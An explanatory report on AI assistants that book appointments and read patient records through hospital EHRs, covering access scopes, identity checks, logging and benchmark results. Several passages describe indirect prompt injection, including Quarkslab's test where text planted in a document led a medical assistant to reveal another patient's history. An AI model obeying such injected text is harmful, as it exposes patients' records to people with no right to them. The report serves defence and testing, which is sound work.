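# AI assistants with access to hospital booking systems and patient records: testing, approval, incident reporting and repair

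## What these assistants do and how they are connected

Hospitals and clinics have begun to let patients and staff book appointments, ask about test results and request prescriptions in ordinary sentences. An assistant handles these requests. It is a conversational system that runs on a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) and can call software tools as well as answer. For example, it can change a cardiology appointment in the same booking system that the cardiology desk uses, while a chatbot without tools could only tell the patient to ring the desk.

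That system is usually the electronic health record (EHR), where a provider keeps its patients' records and often its appointment book. Epic, one of the largest EHR suppliers in the United States, also makes MyChart, a portal where patients read their results and manage their visits. Much of the recent activity has involved Epic's software. An assistant connected to an EHR can make mistakes that have effects outside the conversation, such as giving away a slot that a patient needed or opening a file for someone with no right to see it.

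### One request, step by step

Larkfield is an invented outpatient clinic with a cardiology department, a patient portal and an electronic health record (EHR) that includes the appointment book. Its assistant is built into the portal and has five tools.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What comes back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find slots | A department and a range of dates | Free times | None |
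| Book | A slot and a patient | An appointment number | Takes the slot |
| Cancel | An appointment number | A confirmation | Frees the slot for someone else |
| Read a record summary | A patient | Diagnoses, medicines, coming appointments, recent letters and messages | Discloses part of a file |
| Send a message | A recipient and a text | A delivery notice | A patient or staff member receives the text |

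Suppose a patient signs in and types "move my cardiology appointment to next week". Ordinary software combines this message with the clinic's standing instructions, a description of each tool, today's date and the conversation so far. It then sends everything as one text to the model, which may well run on another company's servers.

The model can return either text for the patient or a tool call, which is a structured request that ordinary software executes. The patient's message doesn't identify the appointment, so the model's first output is a call for the record summary, which lists it. Nothing happens in the EHR until the surrounding software checks that the call has the required parts and passes it on through an API, the interface through which one program asks another for data or actions. Many health APIs follow FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format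 and interface for exchanging health records between programs. FHIR defines a fixed form with named fields for each appointment, free slot and patient. The request includes an access credential, whose scope determines which data and actions it permits.

The EHR returns the summary, which shows a cardiology appointment this Thursday with the number 123. The model retains only the text it receives with each run, so the surrounding software adds this result to the long text and runs the model again. The second run produces a call to find cardiology slots from Monday to Friday of next week. The search returns two free times, and the third run produces a message asking the patient to choose between Tuesday at 10:20 and Thursday at 14:00. The patient picks Tuesday. The fourth run produces the booking call, the fifth produces "cancel appointment 123", and the sixth produces the sentence telling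 the patient that the visit is now on Tuesday. This short request has taken six runs of the model and four tool calls, and has opened part of a medical record.

The order of the last two calls matters. Larkfield has no tool for moving an appointment, so the model has to book the new one and cancel the old one separately. If it cancels first and another patient takes the Tuesday slot before it can book, the first patient has no appointment. Nothing in the loop makes the model book first. The clinic's developers can write an instruction and rely on the model to follow it, or they can build a sixth tool that makes both changes or neither.

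The closing sentence to the patient is also only text. The model can write "your appointment is now on Tuesday" even when the booking failed, and the patient cannot tell from the message whether it succeeded. Anyone who wants to know what the assistant did has to check the appointment book, not just the transcript.

A further weakness is that models do not reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text that is only information. The clinic's instructions, the patient's sentence and a referral letter quoted in the record summary all reach the model in the same long text. Prompt injection is text that the model treats as an instruction although it came from someone with no authority to give one. In indirect prompt injection, that text is in material the assistant reads, such as a letter or a message, rather than in anything the user typed. Larkfield's record summary includes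 recent letters, so anyone who can get a letter into the file can give the model text that it may treat as an instruction.

### Hand-built tools, shared protocols and screens

Larkfield's developers wrote five tools for one EHR. Suppliers would rather build a connection once and use it at many hospitals, and several have turned to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside data sources and tools. Epic plans to support MCP in 2027, according to a report from a conference session in Las Vegas (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). The plan would let Epic users build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and connect them to other applications. It would also let outside agents connect to Epic. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's third-party relations, did not say in which month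 the incoming connections would be released or which clinical and administrative functions they would expose.

Those functions matter more than the protocol. At the same session Brendan Keeler, of the consultancy HTD Health, said that "MCP is just an API" and would inherit the limits of whatever the EHR makes accessible. If an EHR does not let outside software cancel an appointment, a new protocol will not change that. Keeler pointed out that when a function is missing, developers can instead have software operate the screens as a clerk would, which sometimes covers more of a workflow. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that direct connections are generally preferable where they exist because they are faster and cheaper to run.

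That exchange was about speed and cost, but the choice also affects what a hospital can check. Larkfield has a list of five tools, which a reviewer can read in a minute. Software that operates through the screens has no such list, and by default it can do anything its account can do.

### Who is on the other end

People who use an assistant in a patient portal have already signed in. When Community Health Network in Indianapolis launched Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients, it said that Emmie can access only information that patients can already see in MyChart, under the existing account permissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That still includes visit notes, test results and earlier communications.

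The actions a portal assistant may take differ between hospitals, even under the same product name. Patients at Ochsner Health in New Orleans use Emmie to reschedule appointments. According to Sutter Health's *Emmie* page for patients using its portal, the assistant cannot schedule or cancel appointments or send messages to the care team. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the product name alone whether a patient's message to the assistant can change a booking.

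Some patients use their own chatbot with their health records. The EHR supplier athenahealth has built a connector that lets Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, use a person's laboratory results, medicines and visit history when answering questions. Patients set it up with their athenahealth login, choose what to share and can withdraw access at any time, according to TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data*.

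Telephone agents have to establish who is speaking during the call, because the caller has not signed in to anything. MUSC Health, an academic health system in South Carolina, has used a voice agent named Emily since 2024, and Emily has handled more than 2.2 million calls. *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent "Emily" to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy* (Pennic, 2026) describes a direct connection to Epic's scheduling and pharmacy modules, which Emily uses to verify identity, look up prescriptions and log refill requests. Because any patient may call, the agent needs a connection that covers all patients. This is privileged access, meaning access beyond what the person in the conversation could see or change alone.

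Other suppliers are selling similar services. PolyAI (2026) announced a direct Epic integration in August, with PDS Health, a support organisation for more than 1,100 dental and medical practices, among the first users. Patients there can confirm and reschedule visits. The rescheduling function went live in June and completed its first real change within days, according to PolyAI's press release, which gives no error rate. Pennic (2026) reports in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that Amazon's contact-centre product for health care handles appointments, refills and password resets for the patient portal. A mistaken password reset could do more harm than a wrongly moved appointment, because it could give the wrong caller access to a patient's whole account rather than disrupt a single visit.

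Assistants for staff are used by clinicians and administrators, who may open many patients' files in a day. Epic sells Art for clinicians and Penny for billing and operations. Often these assistants only draft text. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, Art drafts a note explaining test results to the patient, which the clinician can review and edit. Other assistants do more. Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, described a tool that reads chest X-ray reports, picks out findings that need follow-up, enters them in the record and can also schedule the appointment, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. The tool can therefore book an appointment based on a radiology report, without any request from the patient.

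### How far deployment has come

Epic launched Emmie in August 2025 to help patients navigate MyChart, including scheduling and bills. In March 2026, at the health-technology conference HIMSS, it presented Ask Emmie, a conversational version that answers health questions using the patient's chart and can, for example, place a parent in the queue for a video visit about a child's pink eye. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* reports that care teams cannot see the transcripts in the version Epic released. A doctor will therefore learn of a wrong answer only if the patient mentions it.

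The most frequently repeated usage figure also dates from that conference. Patients at Ochsner had used Emmie to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments, saving almost 750 hours of staff time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26*. That is about three minutes per appointment, which is plausible for a phone call. The figure is good evidence that patients will use such a tool and that it can complete real booking changes in large numbers. It does not show how many patients gave up halfway, how many ended up with the wrong slot, or whether anyone had tried to misuse the tool.

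Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic added Connectors in October 2026, through which Emmie, Art, Penny and the custom agents that hospitals build can find information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. The word "launches" may be slightly premature, since Epic writes that Connectors "will let" its software complete tasks elsewhere, and Deans gives March 2027 as the month from which developers can distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's marketplace. When an assistant uses a connector, the chain of requests that ended at Larkfield's own appointment book will continue into software that another company runs, where a mistaken tool call can take effect.

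Figures for the whole sector are less reliable. More than 85% of Epic's customers use its AI in some capacity, but this includes hospitals that use it only to draft notes. Imprivata, an access-security company, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Of these, 28% reported agentic AI in production, 44% were piloting or testing it, and 21% planned to deploy it within twelve months (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*). In addition, 72% reported that AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval at least occasionally.

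Imprivata has an interest in the 72% figure because it sells access security to hospitals and, in March 2026, introduced a product for governing what AI agents can reach. The wording of the finding is also broad. "AI tools or agents" covers a transcription app on a doctor's phone as well as an assistant that can cancel appointments, and "at least occasionally" could mean a single case. The figure therefore supports the claim that some AI tools bypass approval procedures, but it does not mean that 72% of hospitals have unapproved software writing to their records.

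The 28% figure needs similar care because "agentic AI" covers many systems that never speak to a patient. Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) found that a much higher share, 52.7% of 182 healthcare operators, reported at least one live agentic workflow. That panel was hand-picked and included health plans, and Black Book warns against reading the result as a national rate. Together, the surveys suggest that live use has moved beyond isolated trials, but neither gives a usable count of assistants that can change a booking or open a record.

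Buyers have started to ask about more than convenience. In *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), Jaren Day, who directs cybersecurity work at the healthcare research firm KLAS, says that organisations need to know what agents can access, what they are allowed to do and how they are being monitored. A supplier can answer these questions on paper and give a convincing demonstration of an assistant moving an appointment. This leaves open what further evidence a hospital should require before it connects an assistant to its appointment book and patients' records.

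## Whose authority the assistant acts with

When Larkfield's assistant requests a record summary, the EHR checks the credential sent with the request and returns whatever that credential permits, whether or not the request is sensible. The clinic can give the assistant a credential that stands for the patient in the conversation, for a member of staff, or for the assistant itself with rights covering every patient. The clinic makes this choice before any testing, and the choice limits what a deceived model can do with the records.

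### How a program obtains access

The usual method is OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's data without learning that person's password. HL7's *SMART App Launch* adapts OAuth to health records. HL7 is the standards body that also publishes FHIR, and developers call the combination SMART on FHIR. For an assistant that a patient opens, the current version (2.2.0) sets out roughly these steps:

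1. The developers register the assistant once with the EHR's authorisation server, which decides who gets access. They list the exact web addresses to which the server may send its answers, and they receive an identifier for the assistant.
2. When a patient opens the assistant, its software sends the patient's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the scopes it needs.
3. The server applies the hospital's rules and may also ask the patient to agree. If it grants the request, it returns an authorisation code, which usually expires within about a minute.
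4. The software exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permission. The server may grant different scopes from those in the request, so the software has to check the reply.
5. The software attaches the token to every API request. The EHR checks that the token has not expired and that its scopes cover the data.
6. Once the token has expired, the software may be able to exchange a second string, the refresh token, for a new one. The new token cannot carry more rights than the old one.

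Ordinary software handles these steps without the language model. It holds the token and adds it to each call, so the model never needs to see it. A reviewer should confirm that a real product works this way, because anyone who obtains a token can use it until it expires.

A scope is a short code in three parts: whose data, which type of data, and which actions. The letters at the end stand for create, read, update, delete and search. "Observation" is FHIR's name for measurements such as laboratory results and blood pressures.

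| Level | Example from HL7 | What it permits | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | `patient/Observation.rs` | Reading and searching one patient's observations | The patient whom the EHR attaches to the token |
| User | `user/Appointment.cruds` | Managing every appointment that the signed-in user can reach | That user's own permissions in the EHR |
| System | `system/Observation.rs` | Reading and searching observations across a health system | The policy that the hospital set for this program in advance |

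A patient-level scope limits access to one patient, whom the EHR identifies in a separate field sent with the token. If that field contains patient 123, the token's patient-level scopes apply only to patient 123, whatever the model writes. However, HL7 warns that an app is not automatically notified when the chart changes during a session. A clinician who moves on to the next patient could therefore receive answers about the previous one.

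Scopes never add to a user's existing access rights. A nurse who cannot open a chart in the EHR cannot open it through an app either, even if the app has the widest user-level scope. SMART has no way to express those existing rights, so a reviewer who sees only the scopes on an application form cannot tell what the assistant can reach.

OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a user-level connection that is already available. The hospital's Epic team enables the app, and each clinician then signs in with their own Epic account. The connection is read-only and cannot override restrictions on a chart. If an administrator publishes the plugin to the whole workforce, nobody gains new access in Epic.

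System-level access does not require a user to sign in. The hospital approves the program once, after which it obtains tokens by proving its own identity. HL7 intends this for cases with no compelling need for a user to authorise access at the time, such as a service that monitors laboratory results or a display of free beds. It suits a telephone agent less well, because the agent is talking to a person whose rights ought to be taken into account.

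At every level, HL7 advises developers to request only "the minimum necessary", in both the kinds of data and the duration of access. Larkfield's assistant has to search free slots, create and update appointments, and read whatever goes into the record summary. It does not need to delete laboratory results, which the wildcard scope `patient/*.cruds` would allow. The wildcard also covers types of data that the EHR may add later, such as genetic results. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* goes further and says that an app that needs only vital signs should request only observations in that category.

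Even a carefully chosen scope can allow more than the task requires. HL7 points out that a scope for adding blood pressure readings also lets an app add any other observation. Similarly, Larkfield needs the right to update appointments in order to cancel them, but that right would also allow changes to the time or doctor. The tool has to set the finer limit, which it can do by offering the model only cancellation.

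### The confused deputy

A program that serves many people often has more rights than any of them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named the problem this causes, using a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users there ran a shared compiler, a program that translates source code, and could choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler could also write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not access. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture notes, describes how a user named the billing file as the destination and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write to the file, and nothing checked whether the user did.

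Like the compiler, an assistant with a system-level credential has more access than the person it acts for. The patient is allowed to see only one record, but the assistant can open all of them, and the EHR checks only the assistant's rights.

Language models make the problem harder to fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable". He compares them with databases, where developers can separate instructions from data so strictly that the database never executes the data. Nothing inside a model's prompt enforces such a separation. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools, and to rely on safeguards outside the model.

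He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This would be hard for Larkfield to follow, because the record summary includes letters from outside senders, who have no rights in the EHR. On a strict reading, the assistant would lose its booking tools as soon as it read one. Few clinics would accept that, but they can at least make sure that no letter or patient can direct the assistant to another patient's record.

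An instruction in the prompt may not be enough to restrict an assistant to the logged-in patient's records. Quarkslab, a security company, tested this on a medical assistant it had built for the purpose. The assistant had one tool, which took a patient number from the model and returned that patient's history. With a basic prompt, a logged-in patient could get another patient's history by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the prompt restricting the assistant to the logged-in patient. The direct request now failed, but an indirect prompt injection, in a document that the assistant read, still produced the other patient's history. Finally, Quarkslab changed the tool to take the patient's identity from the login session. When it repeated the injection with the basic prompt, the tool blocked it.

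Quarkslab tested a single home-made application running on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and gives no success rate over repeated attempts. A newer model might well have ignored that document. The finding about the repaired tool is more reliable because it does not depend on the model's judgement. A programmer could still get the session check wrong, but that would be an ordinary bug in a few lines of code that a reviewer can read and test.

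Larkfield would have to change several of its five listed tools. The model currently supplies the patient's identity for booking and for the record summary, but the surrounding software should take it from the portal session. The cancellation tool is easier to overlook because the model supplies only an appointment number. That appointment may belong to someone else, so the software has to confirm whose it is before freeing the slot. If every call also includes a token limited to the patient in the session, the EHR can refuse a request for another patient even when the clinic's own check fails.

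Epic's Emmie is an example of patient-bound access. Hospitals that use it say it can access only what the patient can already see, and Sutter Health adds that it cannot use chart information from outside organisations linked to Sutter's records. These descriptions are written for customers and patients and are not security tests. An ordinary patient could not tell an assistant with a patient-level token from one with wide rights and a strict prompt. A hospital should ask which credential Emmie's calls carry, and what the EHR returns when a call names a different patient.

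Patient-bound access limits whose data an assistant can reach, but not what it can do with that data. Sutter's separate billing assistant, also named Emmie, can help patients complete payments and set up payment plans. At Larkfield, an injected instruction could still make the model cancel the signed-in patient's appointment. Approval steps and rate limits are meant to address that risk.

### Callers, parents and carers

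SMART provides no way to check a caller's identity, because HL7 leaves user authentication out of the specification. The hospital and its supplier have to design that check themselves.

Catholic Health, on Long Island, uses voice agents from the company Notable to reset portal passwords and recover usernames. Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times* reports "containment", which in call-centre usage means the share of calls that never reach a member of staff, of 54% on the first day and 64% later. Containment measures saved labour, so a call in which an impostor obtains a password reset without reaching staff raises the figure. The health system has since extended the agents to a line with about 600,000 calls a year, beginning with identity checks, triage and routing. If one call in 10,000 on that line ended with the wrong person accepted as a patient, there would be 60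 such cases a year.

Verifying a patient's identity matters more as agents take on more work. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that Amazon Connect Health, which included patient verification from its first release, can now complete several tasks in one conversation. A caller who passes the check once may then have access to several tools.

The model can reasonably ask the questions and pass on the answers, but ordinary software should compare those answers with the record, count the failures and decide whether the caller passes. If the model decides, a caller can try to persuade it, and the hospital is again relying on a prompt. After a successful check, the software should restrict the rest of the call to that one patient. HL7 allows patient-level scopes for programs that run without a signed-in user, but it leaves the parties to arrange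 how the server is told which patient applies. The check should also be as strong as the task requires. A date of birth may be enough for confirming a clinic's opening hours, but it is poor protection for a password reset because relatives and former partners often know it.

When a parent or carer uses the assistant for a patient, two identities are involved, the user's and the patient's. Hospitals call these users proxies, and they can have an odd combination of permissions. A chart from the healthcare provider NOAH (2023) distinguishes full from limited access. A parent with limited access can schedule an appointment, write to the care team and see immunisation records, but cannot view appointments, clinical notes or medicines. This access ends on the child's 18th birthday.

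If such a parent asks Larkfield's assistant to move a teenager's appointment, the model first requests the record summary, which lists diagnoses, medicines and coming appointments. The parent is not allowed to see any of these, but a token bound to the teenager would permit the request. To refuse it, the software must check who is signed in and whose record is open, then apply the parent's access rights. In SMART, the token response can identify the patient, and a separate identity token can describe the user as a related person or as someone who represents several patients. Sutter Health states that Emmie follows existing proxy permissions. Tests should check that an assistant does this.

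Hospital employees can have authority over the same file both as staff and as a patient or relative. Houston Methodist tells its staff that they may not make entries in their own medical records in Epic, and that violations are grounds for dismissal. Staff can view a relative's account in MyChart only after completing a proxy application. A nurse who asks the staff assistant about her son would be using her employer's access for a family matter, and her login alone does not show this.

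### Agents that patients bring with them

All these assistants belong to the hospital or its supplier, but patients increasingly have their own. TechTarget's *Are AI chatbots exposing healthcare's patient engagement limits?* reports that in January 2026 alone, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon One Medical each launched a consumer assistant that takes in medical records.

Booking followed within months, largely through Zocdoc, a US company that lists doctors' free appointments. In August it announced a connection to Google's Gemini that lets the chatbot's users book with more than 200,000 providers (TechTarget, *Zocdoc, Gemini deal lets users book appointments in the chatbot*). A month later it offered its booking system to other partners through data feeds, an API and an MCP server (TechTarget, *Zocdoc opens appointment scheduling architecture to health partners*). In October it opened its infrastructure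 to AI agents (Zocdoc, 2026), which its chief executive called a "contrarian move" in an industry that remains wary (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). By December Meta's Muse could also book through Zocdoc (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*).

Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, thinks health systems can either block patients' agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). They could also admit a patient's agent with access that the patient has granted and can withdraw, which is close to what athenahealth offers for Claude.

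The hospital cannot inspect the prompt or choose the model of a patient's outside agent, which may also be reading the patient's email and the open web. A patient-level token is therefore the hospital's main remaining control. Patients who have no official way to connect an agent may give it their portal password instead. The agent could then access everything the patient can, including a child's record through proxy access, and the EHR would record an ordinary login. Hospitals that refuse all outside agents should consider this risk, because blocking official connections may lead some patients to share their passwords, which is harder for the hospital to detect.

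### How much one credential can expose

The difference between these credentials can be put in numbers. Suppose someone gains control of an assistant's tool calls and uses them to read records until the hospital notices. Then:

records exposed ≤ the smaller of (records in scope) and (reads per minute × minutes to detection)

If an assistant has a system-level credential over 400,000 patients, reads 60 records a minute and detection takes eight hours, up to 28,800 records are exposed (60 × 480 minutes). A patient-bound credential under the same conditions exposes one. The table adds two variations, including a clinician who can open 2,000 charts. All the inputs are illustrative.

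| Credential | Time to detection | Records in scope | Possible reads | Most records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-level | 8 hours | 400,000 | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| System-level | 10 minutes | 400,000 | 600 | 600 |
| One clinician's | 8 hours | 2,000 | 28,800 | 2,000 |
| Patient-bound | 8 hours | 1 | 28,800 | 1 |

With the system-level credential, faster detection proportionally reduces the number of charts an attacker reaches. With the clinician's credential, faster detection helps only if the hospital notices within about 33 minutes, because by then the attacker has gone through all 2,000 charts. With the patient-bound credential, the speed of detection does not change the number of charts reached.

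For the formula to be accurate, the hospital should count records returned, not requests, because one search request can return many records. At 50 records per request, the same attacker would get through all 400,000 in a little over two hours. The figure of one also applies only to a single session. If the same injected text is in the files of 500 patients, 500 separate sessions could each leak a record. The formula also leaves out changes, such as cancelled appointments, which need a separate count.

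Short-lived tokens offer limited protection when an assistant with system-level access is deceived. HL7 recommends a lifetime of no more than one hour for tokens that a user approves, and no more than five minutes for system-level tokens. But a program with system-level access can request new tokens as needed. A deceived assistant is still a registered program, so its software would receive 96 five-minute tokens over eight hours without being refused. Short lifetimes do limit the damage when a thief copies a token but not the secret key needed to request the next one. At 60 reads a minute, the thief would get 300 records from a five-minute token and 3,600 from a one-hour token with the same access.

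### Logs that name the person and the assistant

How quickly a hospital detects a problem depends on what it logs, and SMART also leaves security auditing to the hospital. An EHR that logs only the credential keeps an incomplete record. If the assistant uses a system-level credential, the log shows thousands of reads by the assistant but no caller. If it uses a clinician's credential, the log may name the clinician as having opened a chart that the assistant opened, perhaps because of a sentence in a referral letter.

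Each entry therefore needs to record the person in the conversation, the patient whose record was open, the assistant, the tool call and its result. Much of this information already exists by the time the assistant makes the tool call. Registration gives the assistant an identifier, and the identity token identifies the user. HL7 also defines token introspection, which lets a server look up what a token stands for. For telephone agents, the surrounding software has to add the caller's verified identity.

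David C recommends logging tool use and API calls, and possibly everything that enters and leaves the model. He singles out failed calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their early attempts leave traces. Quarkslab offers two versions of the repaired tool. One checks the patient number from the model against the session and refuses a mismatch, while the other accepts no patient number at all. The second is simpler and leaves less to get wrong, but the first produces refusals that the hospital can log, and a run of them from one session is a reason to look at it the same day.

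The hospital should also know before go-live who is responsible for keeping the assistant's transcripts, how long they are kept, and who may read them. Care teams cannot see Emmie's transcripts, which are also not part of the legal medical record, according to Sutter Health. This keeps the conversations private from patients' own doctors, but someone investigating a wrongly opened file will need the transcript as well as the EHR's log.

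## Testing whether the assistant does its job

An assistant with the right permissions can still book an appointment for the wrong date. Functional testing checks that the system does its intended tasks correctly for ordinary users. It doesn't cover deliberate attempts to make the assistant fail. Testers can do nearly all of it before patients start using the assistant.

### How a functional test is built

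Testers start with a database of invented patients, because a test that cancels appointments cannot run on the clinic's real appointment book. They then write scenarios. At Larkfield, the request to move a cardiology appointment could become this one:

| Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting data | An invented patient with cardiology appointment 123 this Thursday, and two free cardiology slots next week |
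| Conversation | The patient asks to move the appointment to next week, then picks Tuesday at 10:20 |
| Expected tool calls | Read the summary, find slots, book Tuesday, cancel 123, in that order |
| Prohibited behaviour | Cancelling before the new booking has succeeded, changing any other appointment, giving medical advice |
| Pass condition | The appointment book holds the Tuesday visit and no longer holds 123, and the closing message gives the right day and time |

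A fixed script of patient replies fails when the assistant asks a question that the script's author did not foresee, such as which doctor the patient prefers. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, therefore uses a second language model to play the customer. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task gives the customer an identity, a history and a goal, such as getting an earlier flight, and gives the agent a set of policy rules. The simulated customer can also make mistakes, so testers should read a sample of the conversations before attributing failures to the agent.

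Software can score a run by comparing the tool calls with the expected list, or by checking the database afterwards. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in everyday software products, checks the database. Each trial starts from a fresh copy and passes only if the final state matches the right answer exactly, so an agent can pass by an unusual but correct route. However, this method would not catch a Larkfield assistant that opened another patient's summary on the way, because reading leaves the database unchanged. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of business tasks, checks separately whether the agent reached the goal, followed the required steps and respected the protection rules. A run counts as a strict success only if it passes all three checks. Every model tested failed on the required steps more often than on the protection rules.

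Free text, such as a closing message, is harder to score automatically. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, that covers hospital paperwork. It uses a language model to judge 521 of its 1,698 checks. The researchers examined 60 of the model's verdicts and found 93.3% agreement. If that rate holds for the rest, about 35 of the 521 verdicts are open to dispute, which could change the order of two agents with similar scores.

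### CareConnect

CareConnect is an appointment assistant from the American University of Beirut, and its test is close to what Larkfield would need. Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*. They built it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it eight tools, which let it find free slots, book, reschedule, cancel, list the patient's appointments, list doctors, email a confirmation and look up practical information, such as how to prepare for a blood test. Before a message reaches the model, ordinary software searches it for phrases that suggest an emergency or a request for medical advice or a diagnosis. If the software finds one, it sends a fixed reply and the model does not run.

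The test database held 30 invented patients and 60 healthcare providers in more than 20 departments. The 680 scenarios fell into five categories.

| Category | Scenarios | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bookings | 160 | 145 | 15 | 90.6% |
| Changes and cancellations | 130 | 115 | 15 | 88.5% |
| Requests for information | 130 | 120 | 10 | 92.3% |
| Safety | 150 | 144 | 6 | 96.0% |
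| Edge cases | 110 | 100 | 10 | 90.9% |
| All | 680 | 624 | 56 | 91.8% |

At 1,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 8.2% means about 82 failures a day. This assumes that patients' requests have the same mix as the test set, in which about one scenario in six is an edge case such as a date in the past. Real traffic probably contains more simple bookings, but also more misspellings and half-finished sentences, so the live failure rate could be lower or higher. The differences between the categories are mostly too small to interpret. With five more passes, changes and cancellations would have matched requests for information.

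Hasan and colleagues sorted the 56 failures by cause:

- In 21, the patient's wishes conflicted, for example a particular doctor on a day when that doctor had no free slot, and the assistant did not find an alternative within the turns allowed.
- In 18, the conversation ran past six turns and the model lost track of what the patient had said earlier.
- In 11, the model misread a relative date, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday.
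- The other 6 were rare cases, including malformed input and two users competing for one slot.

If the model misreads a date, the patient may have an appointment on the wrong day and find out only on arrival, whereas a patient whose wishes conflicted usually knows that the conversation ended without an appointment.

The assistant made 3,462 tool calls, about five per scenario, and 3,283 (94.8%) were correct. If the 179 wrong calls had been spread at random and each had made its scenario fail, only about 76% of scenarios would have passed. In fact 91.8% passed, probably because the wrong calls cluster in a few conversations or because the assistant often recovers from them.

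Hasan and colleagues write that validation caught every wrong call before it reached the database. Validation could plausibly catch a missing field or a slot number that does not exist. It is harder to see how it could catch a misread date, because a booking for Friday the 16th is as well formed as one for Friday the 9th. A test exposes that mistake by comparing the booking with an expected answer, which a live system does not have.

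In CareConnect's safety tests, the assistant passed 144 of 150 scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 91.5% to 98.2%, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 in every 100. The paper does not break down the six failures by type. It describes emergencies as correctly escalated and requests for advice or a diagnosis as correctly refused, and none of the causes of failure it lists fits a missed emergency. The six may therefore have been less serious errors, such as answering a question outside the assistant's remit. A hospital would want the breakdown because the pass rate counts such an error and an ignored report of chest pain equally. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant misses fewer than 1 emergency in 100, testers would need about 300 emergency scenarios with no misses. CareConnect's 150 scenarios are divided among emergencies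 and three other kinds of request.

The paper's comparison of CareConnect with human receptionists is weak. It gives receptionists a success rate of 85%, a time of 180 seconds per call and a cost of $0.75, and gives CareConnect 91.8%, 6.6 seconds and $0.0324. As the paper acknowledges, the human figures are estimates from industry sources, and nobody tested receptionists on the 680 scenarios. The two sources it cites are web pages of companies that sell such services. The times are also not comparable, because 6.6 seconds is the computing time for three replies, while 180 seconds is a whole telephone call, including the time the caller spends talking.

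### Tests against record systems

CareConnect ran on its own small database, and its developers list integration with hospital systems as future work. Other researchers have tested models on FHIR servers that hold realistic patient records. For *MedAgentBench*, Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) loaded such a server with the de-identified records of 100 Stanford patients, about 785,000 entries. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks of ten types. In one type, the model has to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order a replacement dose according to a given rule. The model could use nine functions and had one attempt at each task, with at most eight rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best, completing 69.67% of the tasks. It succeeded on 85.33% of those that only asked for information and 54.00% of those that called for an action.

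The test software passed on only requests to read data, because the server took about 90 seconds to start and the team did not want to reset it after every change. When a model tried to write something, the software checked that the request was in a readable format and replied that the write had succeeded, without changing the record. A grading program later compared the content with a set of rules. So a model could receive confirmation of an order that a real record system would have refused.

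Scores have since risen a lot. The second version of the test has clearer instructions, tools for calculation and formatting, and a memory that adds instructions after each failure, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 91% on it. *Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on a model trained for healthcare, reports 89.4% for GPT-5.5, 93.7% for the strongest general model in its comparison and 94.0% for Cura. These runs used a live FHIR server that could reject a faulty write. Before the extra training, Cura's underlying model often chose the right action but left out a required field or used a wrong code. The training rounds raised its score from 84.7% to 97.3% in a version specialised for this test, although one of the changes fixed the test setup rather than the model.

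Longer tasks remain much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average, and the test software makes each change the model requests, then checks the resulting record. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single run. When GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, the most common reason was that the model described the right action in its note but never entered the order. Larkfield's closing message to the patient can likewise describe an action that was never carried out.

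In HealthAdminBench, agents operate screens as a clerk would to request insurers' approval, contest refused claims and order equipment. The best agent completed 36.3% of the 135 tasks, and a different agent had the highest success rate on individual steps, at 82.8%. Tasks average more than 12 steps, and a task fails if any step fails, so an agent can get most steps right and still fail most tasks.

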